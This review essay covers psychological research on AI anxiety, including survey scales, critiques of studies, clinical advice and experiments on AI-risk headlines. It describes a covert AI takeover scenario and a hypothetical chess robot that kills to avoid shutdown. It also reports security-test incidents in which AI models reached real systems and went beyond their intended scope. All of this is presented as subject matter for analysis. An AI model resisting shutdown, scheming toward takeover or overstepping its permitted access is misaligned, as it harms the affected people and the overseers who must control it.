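# Psychological research on AI anxiety and responses to AI risk messages

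## What "AI anxiety" means and Johnson and Verdicchio's argument

AI anxiety is fear or unease about artificial intelligence. People may be anxious about losing a job to a machine, having to learn new tools, robots that look too human, or AI that nobody can control any more. Philosophers, psychologists and communication researchers have all studied it. Scientists, company heads and campaigners regularly warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and much of this research bears on whether such warnings frighten people to no purpose, make them give up, or move them to act.

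The catastrophe in question is usually an existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Resignation, or fatalism, means giving up on such a risk because one believes nothing can be done about it. Mobilisation means taking action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and doesn't include merely intending to act. Some critics make a separate complaint, called the distraction hypothesis, that attention to existential risk lowers concern about harms AI is already causing.

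Three questions are easy to confuse: whether people are anxious about AI, whether warnings make them more anxious, and what they do after reading one. A survey can find a lot of anxiety among people who have never read a warning, and someone who reads one may feel dreadful for an evening and then do nothing.

### Fear, worry and belief

Clinicians usually distinguish fear from anxiety by timing. Fear is a reaction to a danger that seems present, with a pounding heart and an urge to escape. Anxiety concerns something that may come later, is more diffuse, and tends to show as worry, avoidance and muscle tension. The review *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance* makes this distinction. Worry is the part of anxiety that consists of verbal thoughts about what might go wrong. *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry Scale*, a study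 of a questionnaire on climate worry, treats anxiety as the wider state, which also includes feelings, bodily symptoms and changes in behaviour.

By these definitions, most "fear" of an AI catastrophe is anxiety, because the danger lies in the future. But neither ordinary speakers nor scientists keep to the definitions. *Understanding the heterogeneity of anxiety using a translational neuroscience approach* warns that many people say "fear" or "worry" when they describe their anxieties, and that the evidence for two separate states in the brain and body remains unclear. It would therefore be a mistake to read much into a survey respondent's use of the word "fear" to describe her feelings about AI.

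Thinking that a risk is high is also different from worrying about it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten may worry less than someone who puts it at one in a thousand. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found that people's ratings of a risk correlated only weakly with their worry about it. He attributed this to rating a risk being mostly an intellectual judgment and worry being mostly an emotional one. He also distinguished abstract hazards from concrete ones that people can sense. An AI takeover is clearly an abstract hazard, and it seems plausible that people can hold strong beliefs about it without feeling very much.

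Other evidence suggests that belief may increase distress after all. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* reports a questionnaire completed by 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. People who worried more wanted more action on risks, and worry explained most of the variation in how much action people wanted. Worry in turn depended largely on how probable people thought the harm was. Neither study was about AI, and the size of the link probably varies with the hazard. We can safely conclude from the two studies that measuring beliefs is a poor substitute for measuring distress, so an experimenter who raises people's estimates of extinction risk has not yet shown that they are frightened.

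Distress is not always bad, either. In *Climate Change* (2016), an interview about global warming, the psychologist Sander van der Linden said that worry often motivates people to deal with a threat, whereas fear can overwhelm them and lead to inaction or denial. According to *Measuring young individuals' responses to climate change*, anxiety about climate change can be a fitting reaction to a real threat and prompt people to act, or it can turn into helplessness and passivity. Whether any of this applies to AI is an open empirical question, and the answer depends partly on whether the threat from AI is real and where it comes from. In 2017, Johnson and Verdicchio argued that most people who voiced alarm about AI were wrong about where the threat comes from.

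### The argument of *AI Anxiety*

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *AI Anxiety*, used the phrase more narrowly than later researchers do, for the fear and trepidation that people were expressing about AI out of control. Deborah Johnson worked at the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio at the University of Bergamo. Their paper is four pages long and has no data in it. They questioned nobody; they took warnings by public figures and futurists and looked for mistakes in the thinking. Their material is therefore public talk about AI, and the paper cannot tell us how many people lose sleep over it. (Appedu and Qin (2025), in *Discourses of fear around AI and their implications*, also study fear of AI as a discourse, with more attention to power and institutions.)

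Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had recently said that AI might escape control with disastrous results. Johnson and Verdicchio welcome the attention to AI's effects on society but call many of the warnings alarmist and unrealistic. They attribute these warnings to three errors.

The best known of these is *sociotechnical blindness*, a term that Wang and Wang later borrowed for part of their questionnaire on AI anxiety. It originally meant a failure to see the people and institutions without which an AI program does nothing. A program is lines of code, and to have any effect it needs a computer, someone to install it, and people who treat its output as meaningful. Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a trading program, which on its own is an artefact. Its output counts as a bid for a share only in a stock exchange, where it works alongside traders, companies and rules. They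 call the whole arrangement an AI system, and they think that anxious people overlook everything in it except the program.

Johnson and Verdicchio criticize a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI learns to improve its own ability to improve. It plans in secret until it is strong enough not to need secrecy, then strikes, leaving humans irrelevant, enslaved or extinct. Johnson and Verdicchio object that somebody has to maintain the physical and social machinery that such an AI runs on. They compare the scenario to a global stock exchange where bots keep trading after there are no companies behind the shares and nobody left who wants to make money.

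The next error is a confusion about autonomy. Human autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act, and we hold people to moral rules because they have it. Engineers use the word in a much narrower sense. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, a longer companion paper, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) roughly define an artefact as autonomous when its course of action is determined while it is running, in response to its surroundings and without human intervention. For example, a program that must buy shares in the best company might find two tied for first place. One version stops and asks its owner. Another picks by a random number, which makes it more autonomous and harder to predict, but no one would say that it has free will. A layperson who hears "autonomous" may well picture a machine with interests of its own and become afraid of it.

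Johnson and Verdicchio think experts make this slip too. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. When someone tries to unplug it, it kills to protect itself, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. It also robs banks to buy chess books and computing power. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that "drive", "goal" and "self-protection" are metaphors when applied to a robot, and that Omohundro has started to take them literally. They ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. To stab anyone, it would need an arm that can grip, software to guide the arm, and sensors to find the victim. People would have had to supply all of these, or at least the tools for acquiring them.

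The last factor is a mistaken picture of how technology develops. Futurists imagine a superintelligent machine but skip the steps that would lead to it. At each step, people would decide what research to fund, what to build and where to install it. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that nothing in the nature of computation makes any particular future inevitable.

Although their abstract uses the phrase "alarmist and unrealistic", Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that there are "good reasons for anxiety about AI", though not the ones alarmists usually give. They argue that the anxiety should be directed not at programs but at the people who invest in AI, design it, embed it in institutions and decide when it has been tested enough. These people may be tempted into negligence, and their interests may differ from everyone else's. Johnson and Verdicchio also accept the alarmists' central point: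 "Inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control." Switching the machines off might remain possible, but the more we had come to depend on them, the more we would lose by doing so. They add that the danger was already quite real for certain systems of 2017, and they conclude that fear and trepidation are justified.

This argument contains two psychological claims, and the paper tests neither. The first is that people fear AI *because* they overlook the humans involved. Testing it would mean correcting the oversight and seeing whether the fear decreases. The second, which is only implicit, is that people might act rather than resign themselves if they feared a company's decisions instead of an unstoppable machine, because they could complain to the company or a regulator. That might not happen if people feel as powerless against large companies as they do against machines.

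### Taking part and being in control

Johnson and Verdicchio are right that AI cannot reach any endpoint without a long series of human choices, but the people who make those choices may not be able to control the result. Every driver in a traffic jam chose to set out, and none of them can end the jam. In Johnson and Verdicchio's own example of a stock exchange, people are involved at every level, and they can still lose money faster than they can react.

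Bostrom's scenario also requires less human absence than Johnson and Verdicchio suggest. In the covert phase, people would keep paying for the electricity and repairing the servers because they had noticed nothing wrong. The deserted exchange is a fair objection to what comes after the strike, when it is unclear who would maintain the power lines, but it is a weaker objection to the earlier stages. The point about endpoints counts against anyone who calls a takeover inevitable, but someone giving a warning need only claim that a takeover is likely enough to be worth preventing. Anyone who gives such a warning hopes that people will decide differently, and so already assumes that human decisions matter.

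The chess robot could act to stay switched on without having human autonomy or a wish to live. Here, "goal" means only the result towards which a program's computations steer its actions. A program that searches widely for ways to win at chess may identify staying switched on as a useful step, since a robot without power can't win games.

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio argue that even a machine that learns stays within the bounds of its program and hardware, and that to think otherwise is to believe in magic. A Roomba cannot climb walls, and a Microsoft Twitter bot that picked up racial slurs from users didn't learn to get into anyone's bank account. These limits are reassuring for such machines, but much less so for a system designed to write and run code on a networked computer. Code can serve nearly any purpose, so staying "within its programming" rules out very little.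 Johnson and Verdicchio were describing the machines of their day, however, and they said that nobody knew whether radically different forms of computing would arrive.

Johnson and Verdicchio reply to most of this by saying that their point concerns responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described a robot dog that learns by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Matthias held that no one could foresee this, so no one is to blame. Johnson and Verdicchio disagree, arguing that the designers who gave the dog that goal and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. In their view, releasing a machine that can hurt people is a human act, and the people who release it are responsible for the results. That seems correct, but people can be responsible for a machine and still be unable to stop it, just as a man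 who starts a forest fire may be unable to put it out. Their reply also makes the missing goal look obvious, but it is obvious in hindsight, after the child has been hurt.

### A hard case from 2026

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error in the tests, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

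Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July as closer to operational failures. That is nearly the reading Johnson and Verdicchio would recommend, which is to look for the people whose mistakes allowed the incidents to happen. By September, Anthropic had instead judged that the models discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task despite the possible harm. In the case that concerned it most, researchers reran the model from points in the original record, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

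People contributed to these incidents in several ways. They misconfigured the tests, and they ran the models without the usual safeguards, which is standard in such testing. Anthropic had also trained two versions of the model behind the most worrying incident, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It released the other version, which staff found more usable, and is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

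Still, none of these people chose the behaviour. Audits before release did not reveal how severe it could be, and Anthropic later looked for a single root cause but did not find one. It also found no sign that the models had aims beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. The argument about autonomy leaves out this kind of case, in which a system with nothing like human free will does harm while pursuing an assigned task. Johnson and Verdicchio might object that "discounted" is another metaphor, and Anthropic reports that its researchers disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief. The reruns don't depend on the answer, since they compare what a model did with different sets of evidence.

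This evidence calls for caution because Anthropic was judging its own product, though it has engaged METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate independently, and because the harm was far from existential. But the configuration error can't fully explain this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which people had deliberately switched on internet access, and a model again went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Given these incidents, the claim in *Reframing AI Discourse* that designers control the behaviour of what they design looks too strong, while the concession at the end of *AI Anxiety* has held up much better.

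## Questionnaires, surveys and clinical writing on AI anxiety

Since Johnson and Verdicchio's paper appeared, other researchers have asked thousands of people how anxious they are about AI, nearly always by questionnaire. Readers can easily misread the results if they don't know roughly how these questionnaires are developed.

### How researchers build an anxiety scale

Researchers can't observe anxiety about AI directly, so they write a few dozen statements such as "I am afraid that AI will...", ask people how strongly they agree with each, and add up the answers. To justify the total score, they usually report a factor analysis and a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Both are useful, but they show less than people tend to assume.

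Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Suppose that people who fear reading an AI manual also tend to fear taking an AI course, but are no more likely than anyone else to find robots creepy. The analysis would group the manual and the course together and attribute what their answers share to one hidden quantity, called a factor. An exploratory analysis derives the groups from the data, while a confirmatory one tests how well groups specified by the researcher reproduce the correlations. The researcher has to name each factor by reading the statements in its group, and the name may be a poor one. Statements can also be grouped merely because their wording is similar.

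Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers are. In its standardised form, for k statements with an average correlation of r between them,

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Alpha rises with both the number of statements and the average correlation between them. With 21 statements, an average correlation of only 0.3 gives an alpha of 0.90, the threshold above which researchers often call it excellent. A high alpha therefore means that the total contains little random noise, but not that the statements all measure the same thing, or that the thing is anxiety.

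### The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale

Wang and Wang published the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale (AIAS) online in 2019 and in print in 2022. They built on older questionnaires about fear of computers and robots, and defined AI anxiety as a fear that keeps a person from interacting with AI. They tested the scale in Taiwan. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) report in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* that about 90% of the respondents in that test were between 16 and 40.

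The AIAS has 21 statements in four groups. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 21 to 147. The sample statements below are English translations of the German version.

| Factor | Statements | Alpha in Taiwan | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | 0.97 | I am afraid of learning how to use AI technologies or products. |
| Job replacement | 6 | 0.92 | I am afraid that AI technologies or products could replace jobs. |
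| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | 0.92 | I am afraid that an AI technology or product could be misused. |
| AI configuration | 3 | 0.96 | I find humanlike AI technologies or products creepy. |

Later papers sometimes misreport these details. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, lists three sociotechnical statements and four on configuration. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, gives 0.916 as the original alpha for configuration, probably a slip for 0.961.

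The overall alpha in Taiwan was 0.964, which implies an average correlation between statements of about 0.56. Some of that consistency comes from repetition, because people are likely to give similar answers to statements that overlap. Separate statements cover learning to use AI, learning to use particular functions of it, learning how it works and learning to interact with it. The three configuration statements describe humanlike machines as creepy, intimidating, and frightening for no reason the person can name.

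A high alpha is weak evidence that a questionnaire measures a single thing. Hajek and colleagues gave the scale to 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025 and found an overall alpha of 0.97, but a single-factor model fitted the answers badly. It scored 0.67 on an index where good models reach about 0.95, while Wang and Wang's four-factor model scored 0.955. The overall alpha can also be high when one subscale is unreliable. In *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students*, the overall alpha was 0.923, but the alpha for the eight learning statements was 0.473. This implies an average correlation of about 0.1 between them, so the learning score means very little in that sample.

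Wang and Wang first used the scale to predict whether people intended to learn about AI. *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* (Lemay, Basnet and Doleck, 2020) notes that more anxious people intended to learn slightly more. The correlation was 0.19, which accounts for under 4% of the variation. This is mild evidence that anxiety can motivate learning, but it concerns only intentions, and nobody checked who went on to study anything.

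### A label that changed its meaning

For Johnson and Verdicchio, sociotechnical blindness was a mistake in reasoning, the failure to notice the people around a program. The four statements that carry this label in the AIAS concern misuse, various unspecified problems, AI getting out of control and malfunctioning, and robots acting on their own. These are worries, and a person can hold all of them without making the mistake. Indeed, somebody has to do the misusing, so a respondent who fears misuse has noticed exactly the people that the blind are supposed to overlook. (The statements about growing dependent on AI, which might seem to belong here, sit in the job replacement group.)

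The same four statements don't test anyone's knowledge, but other researchers have again reinterpreted the label in ways that suggest a lack of it. Lemay and colleagues call the statements "socio-technical illiteracy", and *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* takes them to reflect an inability to understand the inner workings of AI.

Lemay and colleagues gave the AIAS to 65 computer science students at a college in the southwestern United States, 57 of them men, along with questions about attitudes that encourage or discourage the use of new technology. Discouraging attitudes went with more anxiety on all four factors. Encouraging attitudes had a significant link with only one factor, the one labelled illiteracy, and students with more encouraging attitudes scored higher on it. This would be strange if the factor's statements measured ignorance, but it's fairly natural if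 they measure worry about misuse and loss of control, because computer science students who like technology can also worry about what it might do.

Lemay and colleagues conclude that their results contradict Johnson and Verdicchio's view that clarifying the real state of AI would calm people. This conclusion seems too strong, because they surveyed each student only once and didn't explain the state of AI to any of them. Their data can't show what effect an explanation would have had.

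### Totals and the fear of catastrophe

None of the 21 AIAS statements mentions extinction or catastrophe. The two closest are about AI getting out of control and robots acting on their own. Another, that AI may replace humans, is in the job replacement group, so most people presumably take it to be about work.

Someone can be terrified of a robot takeover and still get an unusually low total score. A woman who strongly agrees with the two statements about control and strongly disagrees with the other 19 would score 33 (14 plus 19), less than half the German average of 69.6. A man who dreads everything to do with learning AI but fears nothing else about it would score 69 (56 plus 13), which is about average.

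This makes AIAS totals a poor way to measure the effect of warnings. A warning that moved the woman from 1 to 7 on both statements would add 12 points, roughly a third of the standard deviation in Germany, and a real headline is unlikely to move many readers that far. Researchers who compared only totals could easily miss a real effect. A high average in a population also doesn't show that warnings have frightened people, since the points may come from worries about jobs or software. Researchers who use the AIAS for this purpose should report the two control statements separately or, better, ask about catastrophe directly.

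Comparing totals across studies is risky too. The Taiwanese average was 91.4, far above the German one, but the Taiwanese respondents were much younger, and Hajek and colleagues think both culture and age may explain the gap. Some researchers have used five-point answers instead of seven-point ones, which lowers the maximum total to 105. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis, included both studies that used all 21 statements and studies that used a shortened version with 16. There is also no agreed score above which AI anxiety counts as a problem.

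AIAS scores reflect distress to some extent. In the German survey, they correlated at 0.34 with symptoms of general anxiety and 0.32 with those of depression. Hajek and colleagues compare this with an earlier correlation of 0.31 for climate anxiety, and with much higher ones for fear of war (0.64) and fear of the coronavirus pandemic (0.76). AI may make some people generally anxious, or generally anxious people may fear AI along with much else. Agreeing with any AIAS statement also raises the total, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score higher.

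### Scales that include catastrophe

Some questionnaires do include the larger fears. Li and Huang (2020) collected 494 valid questionnaires and identified eight factors in *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory*. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, the psychiatrist So Hye Jo (2026) lists these as privacy violation, biased behaviour, job replacement, learning, existential risk, ethical violations, artificial consciousness and lack of transparency.

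Li and Huang also describe four ways of acquiring the fear. People may have a bad experience with AI, see or hear of it harming someone else, or learn about its risks from the media. They may also feel a more basic unease about something uncertain, without recalling any relevant experience. These distinctions help in thinking about existential risk. Nobody has lived through or witnessed an AI takeover, so fear of one must come mainly from information or the basic unease. If it comes from information, warnings could matter a lot. But a factor analysis shows only which answers go together, not how any respondent became afraid.

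Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults through Sakarya University in Turkey between July and October 2024. They combined 63 statements from earlier scales and found nine dimensions. Two of these, confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI, aren't anxieties, and willingness to learn had the highest average, 4.03 out of 5. Among the anxieties, fear of a "cybernetic revolt", in which AI acts against human control, averaged 3.03, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale and slightly above the 2.88 for job replacement. Answers varied widely, so an average near the middle doesn't mean that most people were neutral.

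People who used AI were somewhat more anxious about it than those who didn't (3.82 against 3.60), and age made no significant difference. Both results fit poorly with the idea that AI anxiety is mostly unfamiliarity. Uğur and Dursun nevertheless recommend AI education, partly because willingness to learn went with lower anxiety in one of their statistical models. This is weak evidence that education would reduce anxiety, because willingness to learn on its own went with *higher* anxiety (a correlation of 0.61), and the sign flipped only when they held several other measures constant. One of those measures was again "sociotechnical blindness". The sample statement here is that people often overlook the societal consequences of AI, so a high score means the respondent thinks other people are blind to them.

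A newer questionnaire, *The AI Stress and Anxiety Scale (AISAS)*, measures anxiety about AI separately from stress, which earlier scales did not do. Its developers tested it on two representative samples of British adults (301 and 324 people). One of its four factors covers concerns about existence and machine consciousness. Worry about privacy was widespread, but stress from AI was infrequent. People can evidently be concerned about AI without suffering much from it, which is consistent with Sjöberg's findings on other risks.

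### Did AI make 96% of people afraid of death?

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023 for *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*. They reported that 96% had a fear of death connected with rapid advances in AI and 92.7% had anxiety about meaninglessness, and they warned of "a potential psychological pandemic".

Alkhalifah and colleagues used the Existential Anxiety Questionnaire, which has 13 yes-or-no statements about death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation. None of the statements is about AI. The researchers kept the wording but put the phrase "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each one. One item therefore asked people whether, in terms of recent AI development, they often think about death and this makes them anxious. A man who often thinks about death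 because his father is ill has no good way to answer, and may well ignore the opening phrase and say yes.

The table of answers further weakens the 96% figure. Two of the 13 statements concern death. Of the respondents, 271 (90.3%) said yes to "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and 185 (61.7%) said no to being prepared for death and so not anxious about it. The reported total of 288 is larger than either number, so it must count everyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one of the two. That means only 168 people (56%) gave anxious answers to both. Another 103 said both that thoughts of death often make them anxious and that they are not anxious about death.

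Of the 300, 143 said they were unaware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. Yet 138 of these (97%) counted as fearing death, compared with 92% of those who had tried ChatGPT. Recent AI developments can hardly have caused the fear in people who hadn't heard of them.

Other numbers raise doubts about whether people understood the form, which was in English. In the table, 82.3% answered no to "I know life has meaning". That would be very surprising in any country, and it may reflect confusion over reversed statements or an error in the table. The anxious answers in the table also add up to an average of about 9.6 out of 13 per person, but the paper's group averages work out at about 8.8.

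The study by Alkhalifah and colleagues had no comparison group, which would be a problem even if its data were perfect. It recruited whoever responded on social media, and everyone saw the phrase about AI. Giving half the respondents the questionnaire without that phrase could have shown whether it affected their answers. One result suggests a possible connection with AI. People who strongly disagreed that AI might soon take their job averaged 5.85, against 9.35 for those who strongly agreed. But a generally anxious person would probably say yes to questions about both job loss and anxiety.

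Asking about AI directly gives a very different impression. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 US adults in June 2023, about a month before the Saudi study began, and found that most rejected statements predicting doom from AI. The American survey did ask about the disputed question itself, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the studies differ in country, sample and questions. People who reject a prediction of doom may also be uneasy about it, and opinion may well have changed since 2023.

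### Anxiety about AI as a clinical problem

AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis. In a psychiatric review published in August 2026, Jo proposes viewing it as a stress response that can worsen a person's existing problems. Jo describes five kinds, including existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future.

The evidence that AI anxiety causes mental illness is limited. Most studies question people only once and rely on self-reports, and few involve psychiatric patients. Jo cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which stress from AI accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms, but the survey used a general measure of stress from technology, and a single survey can't show whether the stress or the symptoms came first. The review presents no case histories, so it gives little idea of what severe distress about an AI catastrophe looks like in a patient.

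Jo advises clinicians to look at consequences, such as whether the patient is sleeping, working and seeing other people, whether she repeatedly searches for news about AI, and whether she has had thoughts of suicide or lost the ability to tell a realistic concern from a fixed false belief. These are sensible questions that don't depend on any view about AI. Jo also wants clinicians to judge whether a fear is out of proportion to the real threat. This seems feasible for fear of losing a job, since a clinician can ask what the job involves. It is much harder for fear of extinction, because well-informed people disagree widely about how large the threat is, and psychiatrists have no special way to settle the matter.

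The same difficulty affects treatment. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches patients to notice and correct exaggerated thoughts, including overestimates of probability. Jo gives the example of a patient who thinks that AI will completely replace her job and learns to focus instead on the parts of it that still need her judgement. Jo also suggests that patients who avoid AI try it gradually on easy tasks, such as summarising a document. That might well help someone who is afraid of using AI, but seeing AI summarise a document well gives a patient who fears superintelligence no reason to feel better.

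Acceptance and commitment therapy looks more promising here, because patient and therapist don't have to agree on how likely the feared outcome is. Patients practise seeing a frightening thought as a thought, and then act on what they value while still afraid. Jo concedes that few trials have tested any treatment for AI anxiety, so the therapy's advantage is a plausible guess. Jo suggests asking patients, for example, what meaningful action they could take today even if they feel anxious. Jo has relationships and personal roles in mind, but someone worried about how governments handle AI could just as well choose to write to a representative.

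## Randomised experiments on AI risk messages

The questionnaire studies couldn't show whether warnings make people anxious, because the researchers didn't control who had seen one. One remedy is to question people before and after a warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of this kind at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The researchers asked people how great they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved, then compared their answers from before and after the event.

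When answers shift in a survey like this, with no control group, it's hard to say what caused the change. The audience had chosen to come, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for something know which answer the speaker would like. Being asked the same question twice may also make people think harder about it.

In a randomised experiment, chance determines who reads a warning about AI, so with enough people the readers and non-readers will be nearly alike in age, politics, general nervousness and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the warning caused the difference. The result is an average, and it holds only for the message, comparison and questions that the experimenter chose.

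### The distraction hypothesis

Much of the interest in such experiments comes from the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing or could soon cause, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from press articles and interviews. In their reconstruction, such talk distracts by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, helping companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI.

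Swoboda and colleagues mainly doubt the causal claims. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on current harms.

All four supposed effects concern investors, executives, companies and politicians. A simpler version of the hypothesis is that ordinary readers care less about bias and job losses after reading about extinction. This version is much easier to test, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

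### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran their studies online between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short opening text. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

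Participants then rated various outcomes. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of the harm happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with seeing no headlines, with adjusted P values in brackets.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
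|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

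A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers adjust P values when they run many tests, because some can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four tests would be expected to fall below that threshold even if none of the headlines had any effect.

The existential headlines slightly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the range and was no longer significant after adjustment. The capability question also conflated what AI could do with what it probably will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after Study 1 and added separate questions on likelihood and impact.

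Participants rated immediate harms higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood, even if they had just read about catastrophe. They rated the two about equally on impact, which is odd because human extinction should have far more impact than a biased hiring program. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room at the top, or perhaps participants didn't take the catastrophic statements literally.

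### How strong is the evidence against distraction?

The result closest to evidence of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 only just misses the significance threshold, which alone is not a good reason to dismiss it. A better reason for doubt is that the rating rose slightly in Study 3.

The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a small fall but hard to reconcile with one as large as the one in Study 2. Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, because it included no Britons and its participants rated every statement in each category, whereas those in Study 2 rated one picked at random. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, under 2% of the scale's range.

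The other six estimates for immediate harms in the table are all positive, so alarm about one kind of risk may also increase alarm about the other. However, only the Study 1 estimate remains statistically significant after adjustment, and it comes from the muddled question.

Finding no consistent effect does not show that there is none. To show that, researchers would have to specify in advance the smallest fall that would matter, then rule out falls of that size or larger. In the University of Zurich's press statement about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less watchful for current ones. The data support roughly that claim, which is more cautious than the study's title.

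Ratings are also a limited way to study distraction. The hypothesis is about finite resources such as attention, time and money, but respondents using separate scales can give everything a high score. Rankings would force them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked for some rankings, but their article does not include the results.

Experiments of this design also can't test the claims about institutions. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from a year of news coverage, and they weren't deciding which bills to draft or which charities to fund. A foundation might move its grants from algorithmic bias to extinction risk even if the public's views didn't change.

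The political record from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, which followed months of prominent extinction warnings, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later focused mostly on catastrophic risks. Neither event shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Do the messages frighten anyone?

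People can rate a risk higher without fearing it more. Study 2 asked about feelings toward AI and support for AI policies, and the 19 outcomes across the three studies included supporting and signing a petition. However, the article reports effects only on capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't establish whether the existential headlines frightened people or led them to sign a petition. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so other researchers can check for these effects.

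Two smaller experiments measured anxiety more directly. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports a study of 170 Americans shortly after the launch of Moltbook, a site where AI agents post to one another. Participants who read a short article about such sites saw AI as more of an existential threat than those who read about uses of AI that centre on people, and general anxiety about AI showed a similar pattern. Heavy users of AI accounted for most of the effect on perceived threat, another result that fits poorly with the idea that people fear AI because they don't know it.

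The sample was small, and dividing it into heavy and light users made the groups even smaller. The comparison article may also have reassured its readers, which would explain part of the gap.

*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* reports a randomised experiment with 314 people that used stories about AI controlling humans. The stories made people more anxious about losing jobs to AI, and the size of the increase depended on how useful they thought AI was. This result fits poorly with the distraction hypothesis, because a story about losing control made people more anxious about an immediate harm. It also supports Li and Huang's suggestion that people can acquire a fear of AI second-hand.

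So warnings and similar stories can raise anxiety, at least shortly after people read them. Neither experiment shows how long the anxiety lasted or what participants did in response.

### Threat and efficacy

Health campaigners have for decades had to consider how people respond to fear. A fear appeal tries to persuade people by presenting a threat, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail.

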